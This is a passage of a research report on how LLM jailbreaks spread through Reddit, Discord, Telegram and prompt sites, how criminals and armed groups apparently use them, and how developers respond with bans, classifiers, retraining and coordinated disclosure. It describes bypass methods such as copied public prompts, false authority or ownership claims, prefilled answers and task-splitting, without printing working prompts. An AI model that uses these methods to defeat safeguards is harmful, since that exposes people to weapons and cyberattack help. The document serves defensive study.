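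The method used to identify jailbreaks weakens this conclusion. Software scored each message for toxicity, and a conversation counted as a successful jailbreak if both the user and the model exceeded a threshold. This method might miss a polite, carefully staged conversation about nerve agents, but it would count an exchange of insults. The finding therefore mostly concerns crude jailbreaks, which are unsurprisingly simple.

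The tests suggest that persistence and a little imagination are enough to jailbreak weakly defended models, while the best-defended ones take real skill or a sizeable budget. That difficulty gives less protection than it seems to, because only the person who finds a jailbreak needs the skill.

### Public sharing in 2023

The main measurement of how people share jailbreaks covers ChatGPT's first year. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 and identified 1,405 as jailbreaks. No single kind of source dominated over the year as a whole.

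| Where people posted | Sources | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-collection websites | 3 | 509 |
| Discord | 6 servers | 469 |
| Reddit | 3 forums | 425 |
| Existing datasets | 2 | 2 |

The team relied largely on users' labels. On Reddit, they collected posts tagged as jailbreaks and every post in a forum about jailbreaking, then extracted the prompts using the standard format in which people posted them. Two researchers reviewed the extracted prompts. Three people then independently sorted a random sample of 400 prompts into jailbreaks and ordinary prompts, and agreed almost perfectly. The method is reliable for labelled posts but misses jailbreaks posted without a label.

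The sample also misses most of what people share in private. Joining a Discord server takes an invitation link. The researchers searched a public directory for servers that mentioned ChatGPT, examined the 20 with the most members, and chose six that had channels for collecting prompts. This method excluded unlisted servers and direct messages. To avoid detection, some Discord users asked others not to repost their prompts on public platforms. People have the most reason to hide the jailbreaks that work best, so skilled attackers may have better jailbreaks than a public sample shows.

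In the public data, most contributors were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 did so only once, and commenters on such posts often discussed whether the prompt worked at all. But 28 accounts kept refining and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. The most productive was a Discord user who shared 36 prompts on three servers over 250 days and quickly adapted them from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

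Shen and colleagues also sorted the jailbreaks into 131 groups of similarly worded prompts, which they call "communities". About nine in ten groups contained fewer than nine prompts. A typical small group had two contributors, appeared on two sources and lasted 42 days, while the 11 larger groups averaged 24 contributors, seven sources and 208 days. The researchers suggest that people copy and vary a prompt once it has proved effective, and that the rest soon disappear. The oldest and most widespread group grew out of the "do anything now" persona, which later failed on most of the custom GPTs.

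Over the year, sharing moved towards websites where people collect prompts. Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied between 62% and 100% of each month's new jailbreaks. From September, websites supplied more than 75%. The largest was FlowGPT, where users also began to package a jailbreak with a model as a ready-made service, which let visitors use the jailbreak without understanding it.

Five of the prompts succeeded at least 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of these had been online for more than 240 days. The team tested versions of the models from March 2023, so the result doesn't show that the prompt worked on ChatGPT for all that time. Some of the test questions were hardly dangerous, such as requests for legal or financial advice, and GPT-3.5 answered 41% of all the questions without a jailbreak. Jailbreaks made a much clearer difference for questions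 about illegal activity, raising the average success rate on GPT-3.5 from 5% to 52%.

### Where sharing happens now

The Reddit forum for ChatGPT jailbreaks grew from about 13,000 members when Shen and colleagues studied it to about 141,000 by the time of *Dark LLMs* (2025). Membership is a rough measure, since many members only read, and some joined out of curiosity and never came back.

Gasmi and colleagues collected 198 distinct jailbreaks from January to May 2025. Of these, 43% came from Discord, 31% from Reddit, 18% from the code-sharing site GitHub and 8% from security forums. None came from X, which the team also monitored. The sample is small for such precise shares, and the paper's numbers are hard to reconcile, because it describes a filter that passes 2,800 unique vulnerabilities from each day's posts but reports only 352 candidates over five months. The ranking of Discord above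 Reddit is plausible, but the exact figures are too uncertain to rely on.

Most of the collected jailbreaks worked poorly on the commercial models of the time. Across nine models, only 2% of attempts produced harmful content, with rates ranging from 0.6% on GPT-4.5 to 4.1% on Claude 4 Sonnet. But an attacker needs only one working prompt, and even the 0.6% rate means around 80 worked, because each model was tested on about 14,000 prompts (198 jailbreaks, each in 71 rewritten forms).

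By 2026, different platforms seem to have taken on different roles. Ryan Aliapoulios of Open Measures, a company that tracks threats on social platforms, told IT Brew that people discover jailbreaks on the message board 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on the messaging app Telegram. He also said people use X for promotion and to link to the other platforms, but called this a subjective interpretation, not something the data shows.

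The security company ZeroFox monitors the sale of jailbreaks. Its June 2026 *Flash Report* describes a Telegram user who claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly all major models, including Claude Opus 4.8, and a forum member who said that Telegram channels and bots sold jailbreak prompts cheaply. On 10 June, a day after Anthropic released Fable 5, a Russian-speaking member of a dark-web forum claimed to have extracted its system prompt and used weak points in it to get around the limits on security topics. The poster also shared a demonstration and the complete jailbreak file.

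These claims come from people who were selling or boasting, and ZeroFox does not report testing any of them. Anthropic publishes the system prompt, so extracting it is no achievement, and it wouldn't switch off the classifiers. The rest of the claim may be true, but the report contains no evidence that anyone used the file to cause harm.

Criminals can also avoid the problem by using models without safeguards, as some of the underground services mentioned earlier do. Such services offer malicious code, phishing emails and scam websites under names like WormGPT and FraudGPT, according to *Beware EviLLM* (2026).

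*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) tried to measure the trade in uncensored models by searching three underground forums. It found only 32 relevant listings among the 16,106 collected, although they mentioned 61 different models. Nearly two thirds of the relevant listings advertised finished applications. In the others, skilled users explained how to build one at home, for people who didn't want to pay for a commercial service. Someone who can run a good uncensored model has little use for a jailbreak, so the demand for jailbreaks probably depends on how far the best closed models are ahead of uncensored ones.

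### Why copying is cheap

The average jailbreak that Shen and colleagues collected was 555 tokens long, or roughly 400 words. That is about 1.5 times as long as an ordinary shared prompt, but it still fits in a single message or screenshot. People can copy and use it without special software and without knowing why it works. If the jailbreak is universal, many people can use the same text for different requests.

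A price such as FAR.AI's is the cost of finding a jailbreak, which can be spread across everyone who copies it. If a jailbreak costs $14,000 to find and 1,000 people copy it, that is $14 each. A high price keeps out an attacker who works alone, but it does much less to stop a group that shares its results or a seller who can recover the cost from customers.

Sharing a jailbreak makes it easier for developers to detect. They can read Reddit, and a popular prompt leaves more traces in their logs. That explains why some Discord users wanted to keep their prompts off public platforms, and it probably limits how long the most popular jailbreaks last.

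Blocking one wording of a jailbreak doesn't always stop the technique. Shen and colleagues tested their jailbreaks on three 2023 versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate of the main prompts fell from 67% on the June version to 10% on the November version. The November version also refused harmless sums when one of these prompts came first, so OpenAI had apparently trained it, or a filter around it, to recognise the jailbreaks themselves.

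The researchers then reworded the prompts automatically. The best prompt's success rate had dropped to 48% on the November version, and small changes to its text raised it to between 52% and 86%. The researchers usually needed fewer than ten attempts to beat a prompt's original success rate. These results are for a 2023 model, and later safeguards may recognise a technique in more of its forms. But attackers' work has become easier since then, because any chatbot can now produce a hundred rewordings in a minute or two.

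### An old jailbreak on a new model

Sometimes someone copying a jailbreak doesn't have to reword it. In *Security Stress Test*, a FAR.AI evaluation from May 2026, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When they asked plainly for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism, the model refused every request. They then tried three attacks through DeepSeek's official API.

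| Attack | Attacker's time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A public jailbreak for the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2, unchanged | about 15 minutes | 100% |
| A false claim of special authority | about 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Text planted at the start of the model's own answer | about 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The copied jailbreak, which someone had shared on social media when V3.2 was current, was the quickest of the three and did at least as well as the others. It also needed the least access, because it goes entirely in the user's message. The other two need control of the system prompt, and the last also needs control of the beginning of the answer. A customer of a product built on V4-Pro could normally use only the copied one, although the test didn't include any deployer's instructions or filters.

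The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so its answers to forbidden requests were detailed. Struppek and colleagues conclude that any changes DeepSeek made to the model's safeguards between the two versions did not address a weakness that was already public. Their conclusion is reasonable, though outside testing can't show whether DeepSeek tried to fix the weakness and failed or never tried. A new model that shares much of its training with the old one would tend to be vulnerable to the same jailbreaks.

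Other developers' models show that this needn't happen. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 resisted most of the prompts that had worked on earlier versions, and Grok 4 was far less vulnerable to the 23-model template in the later run than in late 2025. How long a public jailbreak keeps working therefore depends mostly on whether the developer acts on it. The developer of an open-weight model has to act before release, because it can't fix copies people have already downloaded.

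### Use by criminals and armed groups

Records of what attackers typed are the best evidence of misuse. In August 2026, Cisco's threat research group, Talos, published an analysis of prompt histories that hackers had accidentally exposed online. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the records came from computers running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, and show hackers of all skill levels using mostly closed models to develop attacks and find exploitable flaws.

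Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* describes how hackers got past the models' safeguards. Many claimed to own the systems they were attacking, or called the work a security competition or an authorised search for bugs, and the models often accepted this without checking. The researchers found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate evasion. Other hackers split a risky job into pieces. Mascellino (2026), in *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks*, reports that they spread the pieces over several sessions, which keeps any single conversation from looking like an attack.

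These records show that real criminals bypass safeguards and that simple lies can be enough. They may make the methods look simpler than they usually are, because hackers who leave their own logs open to the internet are probably not the most careful ones. Whether a false claim of ownership counts as a jailbreak is also debatable. A model that helps real owners test their servers cannot verify who owns a server, so the lack of an identity check may be as much at fault as the model's training.

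Showing that a jailbreak contributed to a particular loss takes more evidence. An analysis titled *260406 Mexico Government* describes a server that an attacker used to break into Mexican government systems and take about 150 gigabytes of sensitive data. Its files included the attacker's conversations with Claude, and the analysis concludes that jailbreaking let the attacker reliably produce attack scripts and tools for stealing logins. If this is accurate, it connects a jailbreak to real damage more directly than the Talos material does. Confirmation from Anthropic or the Mexican authorities would strengthen the evidence, and it remains unclear whether the attacker could have succeeded with other tools. The causal link is simpler in the alleged Storm-2139 scheme, where the harmful images were themselves the output of the jailbroken models.

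The evidence about armed groups comes from 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former Boko Haram members in north-east Nigeria, conducted by Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy and reported in HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. "Boko Haram" here covers both main factions, including Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP). The former members described using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek to help design explosive devices, identify captured weapons, plan attacks and review them afterwards.

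Jailbreaking advice also spreads within organisations, where a survey of websites would not find it. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, Islamic State supplied its West African affiliate, ISWAP, over several years with encrypted laptops, paid subscriptions and advice on getting around the platforms' restrictions. The factions set up AI teams of between five and 20 people. Islamic State's jailbreak training began in 2023, according to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*. Because Islamic State runs its affiliates as a network, Juelich infers that similar training has "likely" reached others.

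Interviews with 27 people are serious evidence that members used these tools and received training, but they can't establish which answers came from a jailbreak or whether an attack would have failed without one. Much of the reported use may not have needed a jailbreak. For example, one former member said in the study that fighters had asked AI how to jump a motorcycle over a trench and practised until they could do it in an attack, according to eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*. Juelich, quoted in ADF Magazine, says users "successfully circumvented some safeguards". Some of this use may date from 2023, when safeguards were weaker, so it doesn't show that the same methods would work on today's models.

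### How fast jailbreaks spread

In the measurements that exist, which are from 2023, jailbreaks spread more slowly than the hours or days people often claim. Shen and colleagues recorded when each family of prompts first appeared on each source, and found that families reached websites an average of 23 days after they first appeared on Reddit or Discord. The original "do anything now" family appeared on one Reddit forum on 8 January 2023, and its variants reached other forums and Discord about a month later. Another family took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit and 109 days to reach websites, probably because its users had asked others to keep it quiet.

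Those figures show when a similar prompt first appeared in a new place, which can differ from how quickly people started using it. A jailbreak might reach thousands of people on one forum in a day but take a month to appear on another site. Private copying could be even faster and leave no public trace.

Most claims about how quickly jailbreaks were found and spread in 2025 and 2026 are not backed by measurements. Gasmi and colleagues write that communities discover jailbreaks weeks or months before formal tests do, and that new variants often appear within days of a fix, but they did not follow any jailbreak over time. Their diagram of a jailbreak moving from forums to GitHub, Discord, X and Reddit shows an invented example. Their scoring system includes speed of spread, but they left it out of the scores they calculated. Open Measures describes which platforms people use, and ZeroFox's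 one-day figure for Fable 5 is the time between its release and someone's claim of a bypass.

A developer that learns of a public jailbreak can't look up how soon the technique will be widely used. Because copying takes minutes, planning for days would be safer than planning for the 23-day average of 2023.

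## How developers close a jailbreak and how long it takes

A developer that learns of a jailbreak can block the accounts that use it, update a classifier to recognise it, or retrain the model to refuse it. An account block can take effect within minutes, a classifier update usually takes days or weeks, and retraining takes longer. The slower repairs do more, since a block leaves the jailbreak working for everyone else, while retraining can reduce the weakness in the model's parameters. None of these repairs changes a copy of the model that someone has already downloaded.

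### Blocking accounts

According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), accounts that cross certain risk thresholds get a closer automated review and sometimes a human one. OpenAI can then monitor an account more closely, block more of its requests, withdraw its access to advanced biology or cybersecurity help, or ban it. With GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September 2026, OpenAI added a milder option by training the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as high risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

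Banning a user does not fix the jailbreak. Anyone else who has the text can still use it, and the banned user can open a new account or use a stolen key, as the members of Storm-2139 allegedly did. Rewording the jailbreak may also keep the next account from attracting attention.

Bans are most useful against harm that takes a long time to prepare, and they do little against someone who needs a single answer. OpenAI expects that someone trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help with problems at many stages, so frequent refusals and bans would slow the work down.

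Account blocks are also harder to apply to one person when the user reaches the model through another company's product. If a bank's customer jailbreaks the bank's assistant, the developer may see only the bank's account, and blocking it would cut off all the bank's other customers. OpenAI lets firms that use its API attach an identifier for each end user so that it can act against one person, but the identifier is optional. When a reseller holds the account, the reseller may have to block the user, as Microsoft did when it cancelled stolen Azure keys.

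### Updating a classifier

To update a classifier for a new jailbreak, a developer trains it to tell examples of the jailbreak from harmless requests that look similar. The developer can then replace the old classifier on its servers without changing the model. The update protects every hosted product that runs the classifier, though products sold through resellers may get it later. When Anthropic brought back Fable 5 with a new classifier, it restored the model in its own products on 1 July 2026 and said only that the cloud platforms would follow as quickly as possible.

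A classifier typically scores each request by how harmful it looks, and the system blocks requests that score above a threshold. Suppose a model receives 100,000 harmless requests and 200 harmful ones in a day, and the developer is choosing between two thresholds.

| Threshold | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that were harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 40 of 200 | 500 of 100,000 | 24% |
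| 0.3 | 6 of 200 | 6,000 of 100,000 | 3% |

The lower threshold catches 34 more harmful requests but blocks 5,500 more harmless ones, or about 160 for each additional harmful one caught. The ratio is this high because harmful requests are so rare. Whether the lower threshold is worth using depends on what the 34 requests could have led to.

The threshold also affects how well the classifier resists jailbreaks. Say a plainly worded request for ransomware scores 0.95, and a jailbreak disguises it well enough to reduce the score to 0.5. The request now gets past the 0.8 threshold but not the 0.3 one. A better disguise that reduces the score to 0.2 gets past both. Lowering the threshold requires no training, so a developer could do it as a stopgap while preparing a better classifier.

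Anthropic calls the extra strictness a "safety margin". It sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to completely block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that professionals also do, such as developing exploits. Low-risk work includes looking for flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic would prefer to allow much of this work but blocks a large fraction of it. It also accepts that the classifiers will wrongly block some plainly benign work, such as debugging. The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than at any earlier Anthropic launch.

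If safeguards also block a wide margin of probably harmless requests around the harmful ones, a weak jailbreak gets the user only into that margin. Anthropic classified every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026 as minor in this sense. Anthropic also decides where the margin ends and real harm begins, so its count of minor jailbreaks depends partly on its own definitions.

A developer can narrow the margin again once its classifier makes finer distinctions. Anthropic's August 2026 update to its biology classifier was a step toward this.

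### The classifier that followed Amazon's finding

In June, Amazon's researchers reported a technique that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The finding prompted a US export order, and Anthropic announced a new classifier 18 days after the order, on 30 June. Anthropic spent part of that time reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, so training the classifier probably took less than 18 days.

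Anthropic reports that the new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in a very small fraction the model may still give information too vague to help an attacker. The classifier also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not say how many more.

The 99% figure for Fable 5 covers only Amazon's technique, not jailbreaks in general. Anthropic gave no figure for reworded versions of that technique or for techniques that work differently. Anthropic also says that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But the earlier safeguards had let Amazon's technique through, so the repaired ones may still have other gaps.

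OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol, then tested the best one on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same share as without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, it solved 10.0%, and after OpenAI strengthened them, it solved none.

Yet testers from the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of their own tests of the same system, often within hours. Some worked during long tasks in which the model looked for vulnerabilities and developed exploits. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

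Jailbreaks are hard to close partly because classifiers miss some harmful content even when nobody has found a new technique. On a deliberately hard test set, OpenAI's monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases. Some of its newer classifiers analyze the model's internal activity instead of the text. That activity differs between models, so OpenAI has to train and tune these classifiers separately for each one.

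### Blocking jailbreaks that resemble a known one

A fix would last longer if it covered the variations that people will probably try next. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues tested whether a developer could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. They had a language model write many variations on each example and then trained a classifier on the results. With a single example of each type of jailbreak, their best method cut the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on similar jailbreaks and more than 15 on a set that differed more from the examples. A technique that had worked on 48% of requests would then work on at most 0.2% in its familiar forms and 3.2% in less familiar ones.

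This is a strong reason for developers to respond quickly, but they can't start until someone notices a first example. If a small group keeps a jailbreak to itself, developers may have no example to work from.

Another proposal needs no example of the new technique because it relies on transfer, which normally helps attackers. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, from May 2026, suggests trying every prompt on a very small model first. The small model writes 20 draft answers, which the user never sees, and a guard model labels each one safe or unsafe. If at least four drafts (more than 15%) are unsafe, the system refuses. Otherwise it passes the prompt to the main model. Harmless prompts almost never led the small models to write anything unsafe, so even a few unsafe drafts are evidence of a harmful prompt.

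The researchers compared this with the same guard model reading only the prompt. Both accepted 98% of harmless prompts, and the drafts reduced the rate of missed attacks by an average of 32.4% across two attacks. The reduction was 57% for an attack that adds machine-made gibberish but only 7.7% for AutoDAN, whose prompts read more like ordinary language. Checking with the drafts took 0.4 to 1.4 seconds, while waiting for the main model to finish its answer and then checking that took up to 334 seconds.

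The small gain against AutoDAN is a concern because jailbreaks in ordinary language transfer best between today's models. The three main models tested were also fairly old open-weight models. The paper argues that an attacker would struggle to write a prompt that jailbreaks both models, because they split text into tokens differently, but an attacker might not have to jailbreak the small one. If the request is in a code or language that only the large model can interpret, the small model will probably produce harmless nonsense, and the prompt will go through.

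### Retraining the model

Classifiers don't change the model's own tendency to comply. To change that, a developer adds jailbreaks, paired with the refusals it wants, to the safety training and trains a new version. The new version can refuse even where no classifier is running.

OpenAI has reported the largest recent improvement of any developer. On the company's own set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI also reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing to check that old weaknesses had not returned. Because the company chose the tests and knew the earlier jailbreaks, the results are better evidence of resistance to familiar techniques than to new ones.

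Astra came out eight weeks after OpenAI published the system card for GPT-5.6. That is quick for a new model but a long time to leave a public jailbreak open, so a developer would normally update a classifier in the meantime.

New training doesn't always help. OpenAI introduced a different kind of safety training with GPT-5 in August 2025, and testers spent about 5,000 hours attacking the model. It did about as well as two older models on an academic jailbreak benchmark, and at least three groups of researchers claimed to have jailbroken it, SC Media reported. A new version can also do worse than the previous one. On OpenAI's tests of the most severe biology requests, without classifiers, GPT-5.6 Sol gave safe responses 94.3% of the time, down from 95.8% for GPT-5.5. Over the same period, the share of harmless biology requests that the model refused fell from 8.3% to 1.1%. Retraining has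 much the same trade-off as moving a classifier's threshold, but the developer can't undo retraining by changing a setting.

A retrained model protects only the products that switch to it. A deployer may stay on an old version for months to keep its product's behaviour stable, and a reseller's customers can't switch until the reseller offers the new version. Even a developer's own products can lag. When OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna in August 2026, its coding tool Codex and its ChatGPT Work product stayed on the July versions, so any repair trained into the August models would not have reached them.

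Retraining a model doesn't change copies people have already downloaded. Some researchers have therefore tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of an open-weight model's training data, so that jailbreaking the model exposes little. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that this worked well in open-weight protein models, but that someone might be able to restore the knowledge with further training.

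Anthropic acknowledges that some jailbreaks may take a long time to patch because they exploit a fundamental ability of the model. The ability to follow unusual instructions might be an example, since removing it would make the model much less useful.

### How long safeguards hold against experts

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, provides the best outside evidence on the strength of safeguards. The institute had broken every system it tested. It measures resistance by how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak that makes a model comply with forbidden requests at a high rate. The first row below comes from the report, and the other two come from Davies' talk in the same month.

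| Comparison | Quicker to break | Slower to break |
|---|---|---|
| Two leading systems released six months apart, for biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Recent models from different developers | about 30 minutes | about 5 hours |
| The same model, for different requests | about 10 minutes (other harms) | about 5 hours (biological misuse) |

The first comparison is the most widely quoted, usually as a fortyfold improvement. The expert broke the weaker system by finding and applying a technique that was already public, but needed a new technique for the stronger one. Much of the difference may therefore reflect whether the developer had closed a known jailbreak. If so, ordinary repair work has a large effect, which is encouraging. But the comparison involves only two systems, and the institute stresses that other systems and subjects improved much less.

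Biological misuse may also be easier to defend against than misuse in most other subjects. The institute points out that a developer can block a category more strictly when it has few legitimate uses. Cybersecurity has many, so developers can't block it as strictly.

Open-weight models were much easier to break. According to the summary published with Davies' talk, the difference was a factor of 15, but Davies did not give that number in the talk. In the institute's report, open-weight models took about as long to break as the less well defended closed ones.

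More capable models were not reliably harder to jailbreak. The institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. Capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes most of the rest to how much work companies put into their safeguards. Extra capability can also help an attacker who writes in a language or code that the model understands but a weaker classifier doesn't.

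In newer tests, the time experts need to develop a jailbreak has not clearly risen. According to The Decoder, the institute's testers developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours in spring 2026, and it worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from verifying the final version. Testing of GPT-5.6 a few months later again produced jailbreaks within hours.

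These times aren't directly comparable with the seven hours from 2025, because the subject had changed from biology to cybersecurity and the attackers had improved. Davies said that the UK AI Security Institute's team develops more sophisticated attacks each time defenders make progress, and in February 2026 the institute introduced an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A system that took six hours to jailbreak with better tools may therefore be better defended than the one that took seven hours in 2025.

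An outside attacker would also probably need longer than the institute's testers, because ordinary users don't get the same access and risk a ban with each failed attempt. In earlier work on biological misuse, OpenAI gave the institute's team versions of the model with some protections removed, let the team read the safety monitors' reasoning, and switched off some enforcement during the tests. For GPT-5.6, the testers could immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each attempt.

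### Exposure after a jailbreak becomes public

How much misuse a jailbreak allows depends on how quickly developers close it and how quickly people take it up. Suppose someone publishes a technique on day 0 that works on the hosted models of two developers and on a model that anyone can download. The first developer closes it at the end of day 3 and the second at the end of day 40. On each of the three models, ten people use the technique on day 1, 20 on day 2, and the daily number keeps rising by ten while the technique works. By the end of day *n*, people have used it 10 × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = 5*n*(*n* + 1) times on each model where it still works.

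| Where the technique works | Days exposed | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| First developer's model | 3 | 60 |
| Second developer's model | 40 | 8,200 |
| Downloaded copies | no end | 50,500 by day 100 |

The second developer took about 13 times as long as the first and allowed about 137 times as much misuse. Little misuse happens in the first days because few people know the technique yet. Real use would eventually level off, since most jailbreak families shared in 2023 lasted only about six weeks, but that would be too late to help a developer that takes 40 days to close the jailbreak.

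The first developer's quick repair may protect its own products more than it protects the public. If everyone it blocked had switched to the second developer's model, which wasn't repaired until day 40, the jailbreak would have been used 16,400 times across the two models, the same as if both developers had waited until day 40. After that, those people could still use a downloaded copy of a model. The resulting harm depends on how much less capable the remaining models are than the first developer's.

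If a variation gets past the new classifier, the count of days to a fix starts again. People may also have used the technique privately before it was published. If the person who finds a jailbreak reports it to developers first, they can fix it before it becomes public.

OpenAI and Anthropic now have teams that respond to jailbreak reports around the clock. For the most severe cases, Anthropic has promised to start putting preliminary protections in place as soon as it confirms the severity, but a full repair could still take weeks.

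### Whether raising the cost is enough

Anthropic thinks full resistance is probably impossible, and OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model. Neither company has proved its claim, and both benefit if customers and governments don't expect perfection. But the institute has broken every system it has tested, which supports both claims, and no developer has yet shown a counterexample. The more useful disagreement is about whether making jailbreaks difficult is enough.

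On cybersecurity, OpenAI argues that a serious attack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, so the effort rises steeply if each exchange needs its own jailbreak. If an attack takes 50 exchanges and the safeguards have a 10% chance of blocking each one, the chance of finishing without a block is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. However, an attacker who can retry after each block needs only about 56 attempts in total, which is hardly a deterrent. The argument therefore depends on blocks having consequences, such as a suspended account. It is also much weaker against universal jailbreaks, and the ones the institute found in GPT-5.6 kept working through long tasks.

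The UK AI Security Institute makes a different case, that strong safeguards on the most capable models delay dangerous abilities from becoming cheap and widely available, which gives others time to prepare. It calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". For cybersecurity the delay seems to be months. The institute found in 2026 that recent open-weight models performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Software companies can fix a lot of vulnerabilities in that time if they have access to the better models. It is harder to see what a few months would achieve against a biological weapon, where preparation means things like vaccines and stockpiles.

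Unless the developer repairs jailbreaks quickly, the high cost of finding one does not deter groups that share them, because they can spread the cost over many uses. A jailbreak that cost $14,000 to find comes to about $230 a use over the first developer's 60 uses, but only $1.70 a use over the second developer's 8,200.

For this reason, making jailbreaks harder to find seems a reasonable goal against amateurs and ordinary criminals, provided that developers close them in days rather than months. It offers much less protection against a government or a well-funded criminal group, which can easily spare seven hours of an expert's time. These attackers also have strong reasons to keep a jailbreak secret, so the developer may never learn that there is anything to repair.

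## How jailbreaks are reported when many developers are affected

If a jailbreak works on eight companies' models, all eight have to learn about it before they can close it. Security researchers already use coordinated disclosure for software flaws that affect many companies. The finder reports the flaw privately, the finder or a coordinator tells every company whose product has it, the companies get a limited time to repair it, and then the finder publishes. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated software reports this way since 1988. In an August 2026 essay, Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that AI needs the same system.

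The procedure needs changes to work for jailbreaks, because anyone can copy a jailbreak immediately and a developer may never fully fix the weakness behind it.

### Adapting coordinated disclosure to jailbreaks

A useful jailbreak report has to include the jailbreak. Anthropic, for example, asks in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* for enough detail to replicate the problem. Anyone who reads the report can then use the attack by pasting it into a chat box. The evidence can be dangerous too, since the most convincing proof that a jailbreak works is the harmful answer. If the evidence includes child sexual abuse images, possessing it may be a crime. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems and found that few offered any guidance on this.

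Developers also need to know where the jailbreak worked. A software report can usually give a version number, but a model's behaviour may depend on its version, its reasoning setting and the product around it. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need these details to fix a flaw. Most of the forms had a field only for the model's name or left the other details to an open text box.

Working out whom to notify about a jailbreak is harder than it is for a software flaw. A company can search its systems for a faulty library, but nobody knows which models a jailbreak affects until someone tries it on them. Each test may break the model developer's usage policy, and the promises not to sue that protect ordinary security researchers may not clearly cover it.

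Telling more companies also makes a leak more likely. If each company that receives a jailbreak has an independent 2% chance of leaking it before the repair, telling eight companies carries a risk of about 15%. But leaving a company out can be worse. If the slower developer in the earlier example took 40 days only because nobody had told it, an email could have prevented nearly all the misuse of its model.

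The time limit gives a company a chance to repair the flaw and a reason not to put it off. In software, it is usually a few months. A developer can often update a classifier in days or weeks, so three months seems too long for that. Retraining a model may take longer than three months, and no deadline helps with copies that people have already downloaded.

A disclosure deadline can also pass before the vendor fixes the flaw. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* describes flaws that the security researcher Johann Rehberger found in AI products. In what Willison calls "an alarming number of cases", the vendor had not fixed the problem after 90 or 120 days, and Rehberger published anyway. Those flaws were mainly prompt injections, but someone who reports a jailbreak can also have to choose between publishing before a fix and waiting longer.

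Publishing a software flaw lets customers know to install the repair, but customers of a hosted model have nothing to install. Publishing the full jailbreak prompt would also help people attack every model that still has the weakness. Publication can still pressure slow developers and alert deployers that they should limit what their assistants can access, and a general description achieves most of this without the prompt.

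The researcher who tested one template on 23 models shared it privately with the developers that could be reached. The published account gives the results for each model and names the broad types of technique, but leaves out the template. Some developers fixed the problem, while others went on releasing new frontier models without addressing it.

### The CERT/CC note of April 2025

CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), also known as VU#667211, is a public record of one attempt to coordinate a response among many AI developers. It covers two techniques. David Kuzsmar reported the first, which he named "Inception" and which used a fictional scenario. Jacob Liddle reported the second, which alternated between ordinary questions and forbidden ones. Each worked with almost the same wording on every service listed for it, and CERT/CC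 took this as a sign of a systemic weakness in many popular AI systems.

CERT/CC published the note on 25 April 2025 and last revised it four days later.

| Service | Company notified (2025) | Days before publication | Listed for the first jailbreak | Listed for the second | Statement recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 6 March | 50 | yes | yes | none |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 6 March | 50 | yes | yes | none |
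| Gemini (Google) | 6 March | 50 | yes | yes | none |
| Mistral AI | 6 March | 50 | yes | yes | none |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | yes | yes | 27 March |
| Meta AI (Meta) | 18 March | 38 | yes | no | none |
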